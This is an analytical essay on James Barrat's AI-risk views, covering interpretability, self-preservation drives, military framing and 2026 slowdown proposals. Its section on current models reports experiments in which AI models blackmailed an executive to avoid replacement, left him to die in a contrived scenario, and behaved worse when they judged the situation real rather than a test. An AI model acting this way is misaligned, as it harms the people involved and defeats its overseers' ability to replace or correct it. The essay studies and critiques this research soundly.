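Barrat conflates explaining a neural network with predicting its output. Researchers can read every number inside a network but can't explain what the numbers do. But people can often predict things they can't explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. Similarly, engineers can run a network on a million cases and estimate how often it will fail on similar ones. These estimates are unreliable for situations unlike those tested, for very rare failures, and for any system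 that behaves differently when it detects a test. So Barrat was right that testing cannot guarantee safety, but wrong that the output can't be predicted at all.

Barrat also predicts that these unpredictable machines will seek resources and resist being switched off. Benson-Tilsen and Soares show how a machine can be unpredictable and still allow such forecasts. Someone playing against a much stronger chess program cannot predict its next move but can be very confident that it will win. That confidence comes from knowing that the program is built to win. Nobody writes a goal into a modern language model in the same way, so its makers have to infer from its behaviour what goals, if any, it has.

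Goertzel agreed with Barrat that general intelligence on realistic computers would involve some fundamental unpredictability. He took this as a reason to give up on proofs of safety and learn from experiments instead.

Interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside neural networks, has made them somewhat less opaque since 2013. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how one of the company's models wrote rhyming verse. The model identified possible rhymes before starting a line, and when the researchers changed the planned word, it wrote a different line to fit. Their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those explanations captured only part of what the model was doing.

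### Self-preservation in current models

Barrat told WXXI in May 2026 that experiments by Anthropic and others had confirmed Omohundro's drives. In one experiment, he said, an AI had arranged for its maker to be gassed in a place with no oxygen because the man planned to unplug it.

He was almost certainly thinking of Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), which tested 16 leading models from several developers. The researchers gave each model control of a fictional company's email. In the main scenario, the model reads that an executive is about to replace it and is having an affair. The company's new direction also conflicts with the goal in the model's instructions. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In further tests, either the threat of replacement or the conflict of goals could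 be enough on its own. Many models wrote that blackmail was unethical before doing it, so they understood what people would want, in McCluskey's sense, and acted against it.

The oxygen detail in Barrat's retelling comes from a more extreme version of the scenario. The executive is already trapped in a server room with lethal oxygen and temperature levels, and the model can cancel the automatic call for help. Most of the models did so in at least some runs. Barrat's retelling is wrong in several ways. The man was a fictional executive who had not made the AI, and the model did not plan his murder, trap him in the room or remove the oxygen. It did leave him to die in the story, which is still alarming.

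The researchers called this version extremely contrived. Their scenarios left the models few good options and put the incriminating facts close together, which may have suggested to the models that they were supposed to use them. At the time, the researchers knew of no such case in real use. Some models also suspected that they were being tested. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55% of runs where it said the situation was real, and in under 7% of runs where it said it was being tested. This could mean that models behave worse when they think the stakes are real, though what a model writes about its beliefs is not a reliable guide to them. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compared research on AI scheming with 1970s attempts to teach apes language, and criticised its reliance on anecdotes and lack of proper controls.

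The blackmail rates come from models from mid-2025 and are weak evidence of how often later ones would do the same. They do answer Marcus's objection, since some machines will now act against people to avoid replacement, at least in a simulation. But they don't show that Omohundro was right about the cause. His machines resist being switched off because they have calculated that it would harm their goal. A language model was also trained on a great many stories in which people and fictional computers fight to stay alive, and it might be continuing one of those. Adding an instruction not to endanger people made the harmful behaviour less common without eliminating it, which fits either explanation.

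Training could produce similar traits without any such calculation. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for succeeding at tasks, which strengthens the habits that led to success. If the tasks are varied, habits that help with many of them may gain the most. Omohundro's drives are useful for many tasks almost by definition, so training might strengthen them, even in a model far from perfectly rational. But a model rewarded for shutting down when asked would learn to do that instead.

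## What Barrat and Danaylov thought should be done

If a capable machine is likely to resist correction, its makers have to get it right before they switch it on. Barrat doubted that the people paying for AI would wait that long. He told Danaylov that AI was more like ballistic missiles than video games.

### Missiles and video games

Danaylov noted the comparison but not Barrat's reasons for it. The closest thing to an explanation comes from 33rd Square, which reported that Barrat worried the NSA and the CIA were "probably using DARPA", the Pentagon's research agency, to create AI for military purposes without considering what would happen in an intelligence explosion.

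Barrat told Smithsonian magazine that AI was a dual-use technology like nuclear fission and that 56 countries were developing battlefield robots. He also told the magazine that many AI researchers had DARPA contracts and avoided raising issues they considered political. In *Promise & Perils of AI* (2013), a Coast to Coast AM radio interview from the day before Danaylov released his own interview, Barrat said that many companies were developing AI in secret.

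This shows that armed forces wanted AI, which nobody disputed, but it is weak evidence of a hidden military project to build AGI, since companies keep harmless products secret too. In *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a review for a US Air Force journal, Berke wrote that Barrat drew "sinister conclusions" from Google's secrecy and DARPA's aims. Barrat was right about the military money, since DARPA paid for the research that led to Siri, but the product in that case was a phone assistant.

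The comparison works well in some respects. A faulty video game only inconveniences its buyer, and its makers can patch it. A ballistic missile kills people who had no say in the launch, and nobody can call it back. An AI that had copied itself onto computers around the world would be similarly hard to recall.

But a missile has no goals. It is dangerous because of what its owners might do with it, and fear of retaliation can deter them. Barrat was mainly afraid of a machine that pursues its own aims against its owners' wishes. Governments also own the missiles, while private companies built today's leading AI systems and sell them to the public. The chips those companies use to train neural networks descend from graphics cards made for video games.

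By May 2026 Barrat thought that even comparing AI to nuclear weapons understated its danger. He told WXXI that people can mostly clean up after an atom bomb within a few generations, whereas AI "goes and goes". His claim about cleanup may be true of one bomb, but hardly of a nuclear war.

Danaylov had thought about military AI for years. In Philosophy Portal's *The Technological Singularity as Story*, a 2026 interview, he recalls writing a master's thesis on drone warfare around 2007. In it, he argued that increasingly automated machines were, for the first time, deciding whether a person lived or died. He didn't say in his notes whether he liked the missile comparison.

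### Studying a machine that does not exist

Barrat and Danaylov also discussed how anyone can study AI before creating it. Barrat called a science of smarter-than-human machines his book's "one big agenda", but neither written account of the recording explains what scientists would study before the machines existed.

Physicists did something similar in the 1940s. Before the first atomic test, some worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and they calculated that it would not. They could do this because they already knew a good deal about how atomic nuclei react. Nobody has comparable laws for minds. The nearest thing is Omohundro's argument from economics, which describes an ideal reasoner that no actual machine matches.

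Goertzel's alternative is to build early systems and experiment on them. This produces real evidence, but about weak machines, which may behave well only because they are weak. AI companies have in effect followed Goertzel. Most of what researchers know about how advanced models behave, including the blackmail results, comes from models that companies had already built. Barrat's order of work would have produced little of this knowledge.

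His order may still be right, because people can learn a great deal from a dangerous machine but learn it too late. But nobody could complete a science of superintelligence in advance. At some point somebody has to build a slightly more capable machine and study what it does, so the practical disagreement is about how large each step should be and how long to study the result.

### The proposals of 2013

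Apart from his praise for MIRI, Barrat's proposals from that time are in the Smithsonian interview, and he may or may not have mentioned them to Danaylov.

Barrat wanted AI developers to hold their own version of the 1975 Asilomar conference in California. Biologists had suspended some experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA combined from different organisms), and at Asilomar they agreed on safety rules. He credited the rules with the lack of accidents since, "so far as we know", and with the benefits of gene therapy and genetically modified crops.

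The biologists had an easier problem. Most of them depended on public money, the main American funder could refuse grants to anyone who broke the rules, and few companies had much to lose yet. Barrat predicted that a virtual human brain at the price of a computer would be "the most lucrative commodity in history", which is a good reason to expect AI companies to be harder to restrain. AI researchers did meet at Asilomar in January 2017 and endorsed 23 principles, including one against cutting corners on safety to win a race, but they had no means of enforcing them.

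Barrat also proposed a partnership between governments and companies, something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in which AI makers would share ideas about security. He expected Google and IBM to resist sharing their secrets and the Pentagon to resist opening its laboratories to China, so he thought public awareness would have to push them to cooperate.

The most technical proposal was Omohundro's "scaffolding". People would start with a limited AI that they could prove was safe. It would help them build a more capable one and prove that it was safe too, and so on. The attraction is that people only have to check a proof, which is usually much easier than finding one, and don't have to understand a machine far cleverer than themselves.

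The weak point is the definition of "safe", which must be precise enough for mathematics and also cover what people care about. Barrat told Smithsonian magazine that moral norms differ between cultures, change over time and depend on context. If the first definition left something out, every later machine could satisfy it and still be dangerous. The chance of failure also grows with each step. If each step has an independent 99% chance of preserving safety, the chance that ten steps all preserve it is about 90%. At 95% per step, it is about 60%.

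Scaffolding is also hard to reconcile with Barrat's view that neural networks can never be verifiably safe. If he is right, scaffolding needs a different kind of AI from the one companies went on to build.

Even sympathetic readers thought the book offered few remedies. Baum counted only about half a chapter on what anyone could do about the danger. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI at the time, feared the book would leave readers hopeless. Barrat more or less conceded the point by answering "Solutions" when Smithsonian magazine asked him what questions were still unanswered.

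Baum thought people could either design safe AI or refrain from designing dangerous AI. He thought the second was possible because destroying humanity is in nobody's interest, and he suggested starting with a ban on high-frequency share trading. But a company may believe that its own machine is safe, or that a rival will build a worse one if it stops. Either belief would be enough to keep the company building, however much its managers wanted to survive.

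Berke thought that Barrat, Kurzweil and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had all neglected encouraging examples. Cooperation, safeguards and technical limits had kept terrifying predictions about nuclear weapons and space travel from coming true. This is a fair complaint about a book that leaves readers hopeless, although the predictions about nuclear weapons could still come true.

### Positive bias and the chances of survival

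Danaylov lists "the positive bias in the singularity community" and "our current chances of survival" among the interview's topics. Neither he nor 33rd Square reports what the two men said about them, or whether Barrat put a number on the chances of survival.

In the Smithsonian interview, Barrat blamed complacency partly on normalcy bias, the tendency to carry on as usual while a disaster develops. The singularity community had another reason for optimism because Kurzweil offered it an end to disease and ageing. These reasons may explain people's optimism, but they don't show that it is mistaken. Barrat could also be biased, having spent years writing a book about catastrophe.

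According to Berke, Barrat argued that even a low probability of extinction is more urgent than a fairly certain but modest harm, such as a self-driving car injuring a pedestrian. That depends on how low the probability is. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million deaths on average, which easily justifies his concern. At a one-in-a-billion chance, the average would be eight deaths, and the cars would matter more.

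On WXXI in 2026, the presenter Evan Dawson said that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at 2%, and that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put it at about 25%. Dawson said nobody would board an aeroplane with those odds. Barrat agreed but gave no figure of his own, though he had already called it "practically too late". The comparison with flying is persuasive only if humanity would be safe without advanced AI, and I. J. Good thought in 1965 that humanity needed an ultraintelligent machine to survive.

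### Danaylov's own view

A few months before he interviewed Barrat, Danaylov discussed some of the same subjects as a guest on the Futurology Podcast. In his July 2013 summary of the hour-long conversation, *Socrates Gets Interviewed on the Futurology Podcast*, he listed topics including hard and slow takeoffs, pessimism and optimism, and whether to wait and see or take a "proactive approach to the future", but did not state which side he took.

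Danaylov later told Philosophy Portal that he had been "a total singularity fan" for four or five years, until the science fiction writer Karl Schroeder advised him to treat the singularity as one camera lens among many. He was unsure when this happened, and his guesses range from about 2012 to 2016, so he may have changed his mind before or after he met Barrat. He also remembered asking engineers at technical conferences in 2011 and 2012 whether their work was a good thing, and becoming unpopular for it. If he remembered correctly, he was probably already open to a guest who complained of positive bias.

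By 2026 Danaylov objected to Kurzweil for a different reason from Barrat's. Kurzweil describes six epochs of history that end with intelligence spreading through the universe until it "wakes up". Danaylov finds this religious because it promises a heaven of immortality and abundance and gives humanity a special part in reaching it. He also rejects Silicon Valley's claim that nobody can stop or steer technology, writing in *The Singularity Is a Story, Not a Prison* (2026) that the future is a story, "and that means it is up for grabs".

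Danaylov, who grew up in communist Bulgaria, draws his main evidence from history. He points out that countries with roughly the same technology built fascism, communism and democracy. People therefore had choices about how to use it. This is a good argument against calling a particular future inevitable, but it does not address Barrat's fear of machines that follow their own aims in any kind of society. Danaylov partly accepts this. He thinks that AI has to get its sense of good and bad from people, and that "the moment we lose control over the context, we are in trouble."

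On his website, Danaylov has also argued that a decentralised "multiplicity" would be safer and ethically better than a singularity. He told Philosophy Portal that life survives by evolving along many paths at once, so one failure does not end everything. Variety among machines gives the same protection only if people or other machines can contain a failure. If they can't, adding more systems raises the risk. If ten independent systems each have a 5% chance of going catastrophically wrong, the chance that at least one does is about 40%.

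These are Danaylov's opinions from long after the interview, and nobody should read them back into it as objections that he put to Barrat.

### "Let's just unplug it"

Barrat's demands have since grown. When he published his sequel in 2025, he asked for "strong oversight, regulations, and a commitment to transparency", according to Next Big Idea Club's *The Intelligence Explosion*. In May 2026, Dawson asked him whether the first step, however unlikely, would be to unplug AI, and Barrat said he had no reservation about it. If he were king, he would take AI away from children, sensitive infrastructure and the internet, and pay for a research project on the scale of Los Alamos, where the United States designed the atom bomb, to work out how to make AI safe.

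Barrat did not distinguish between unplugging the present models and halting work on stronger ones. Researchers need working models to find out what happens inside them, so unplugging the present ones would hinder the research he wants, but halting work on stronger ones would give researchers time to catch up.

He has also lost faith in MIRI, which he praised in 2013. He told WXXI that its researchers had worked on safe AI for twenty years and "haven't gotten anywhere". This is too harsh, since they produced some of the mathematics behind the argument about AI drives, but they have no method for making a superintelligence safe. MIRI's Nate Soares, who co-wrote that mathematics, now argues for the same remedy as Barrat. On a Carnegie Endowment podcast, Soares called on the United States, China and other countries to work together to stop superintelligence.

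Barrat would keep everything stopped until an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency existed. He told WXXI that a country needs the agency's approval before it can build a nuclear power plant or start a plutonium refinery, and that inspectors can go inside and "look down your silos" to check that everything is more or less safe.

Much of this is wrong. National regulators license power plants, and the IAEA's safety standards are mostly advice. Under agreements that governments have signed, its inspectors mainly check that those governments are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. If Barrat meant missile silos, Americans and Russians inspected each other's under separate treaties. A government can also expel IAEA inspectors, as North Korea did in 2002, four years before its first nuclear test.

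Barrat therefore wants an agency considerably stronger than the one he names, the IAEA. Its job would also be harder, because a trained AI model is a file that people can copy, while nuclear inspectors can weigh plutonium, and the IAEA treats eight kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb. An AI inspectorate could count chips and watch data centres, which are hard to hide, but governments would have to agree on how much computing was too much and keep lowering the limit as programmers learned to get the same results with less.

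A WXXI listener objected that China, Russia and the intelligence services would carry on in secret despite any treaty, so the best defence was to have your own powerful AI. Barrat replied that he hoped China also wanted to survive, and that fear would eventually bring the two countries together. Earlier in the programme he had said that this might take a "chastening accident", a phrase he borrowed from the ethicist Wendell Wallach, but he doubted that people would survive one involving AI. If he is right, it is hard to see what would frighten both governments in time.

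### Attempts to slow down in 2026

Amodei also wants to slow AI down, but he thinks a halt is "infeasible and undesirable" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). In "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", published on 30 November, he announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The main purposes were to improve alignment and to better protect the model against theft, according to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

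Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. Amodei presents this as a small first step towards a legal speed limit on AI that improves itself, so it responds directly to Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. If every developer kept to it, ten successive generations of models would require at least 140 days of waiting, which would rule out a takeoff in hours through new models. But only one company is trying this, as an experiment, and it would not cover a model that improved itself without anyone training a new one.

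Amodei calls the six-week training delay very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay may well set Anthropic back considerably, but it will do little to slow AI as a whole if the company's rivals keep going.

Amodei wants legislation to bind the rivals too, requiring risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators with the same sort of access as employees. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Barrat would presumably make the same complaint.

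In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that is much closer to what Barrat wants. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has set rules for it. People who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and the United States would seek agreements to stop superintelligence everywhere. Its definition of superintelligence includes systems that only "match" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, so the ban would also cover AGI.

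Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that some employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill. But it was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules, and it had not become law by early December.
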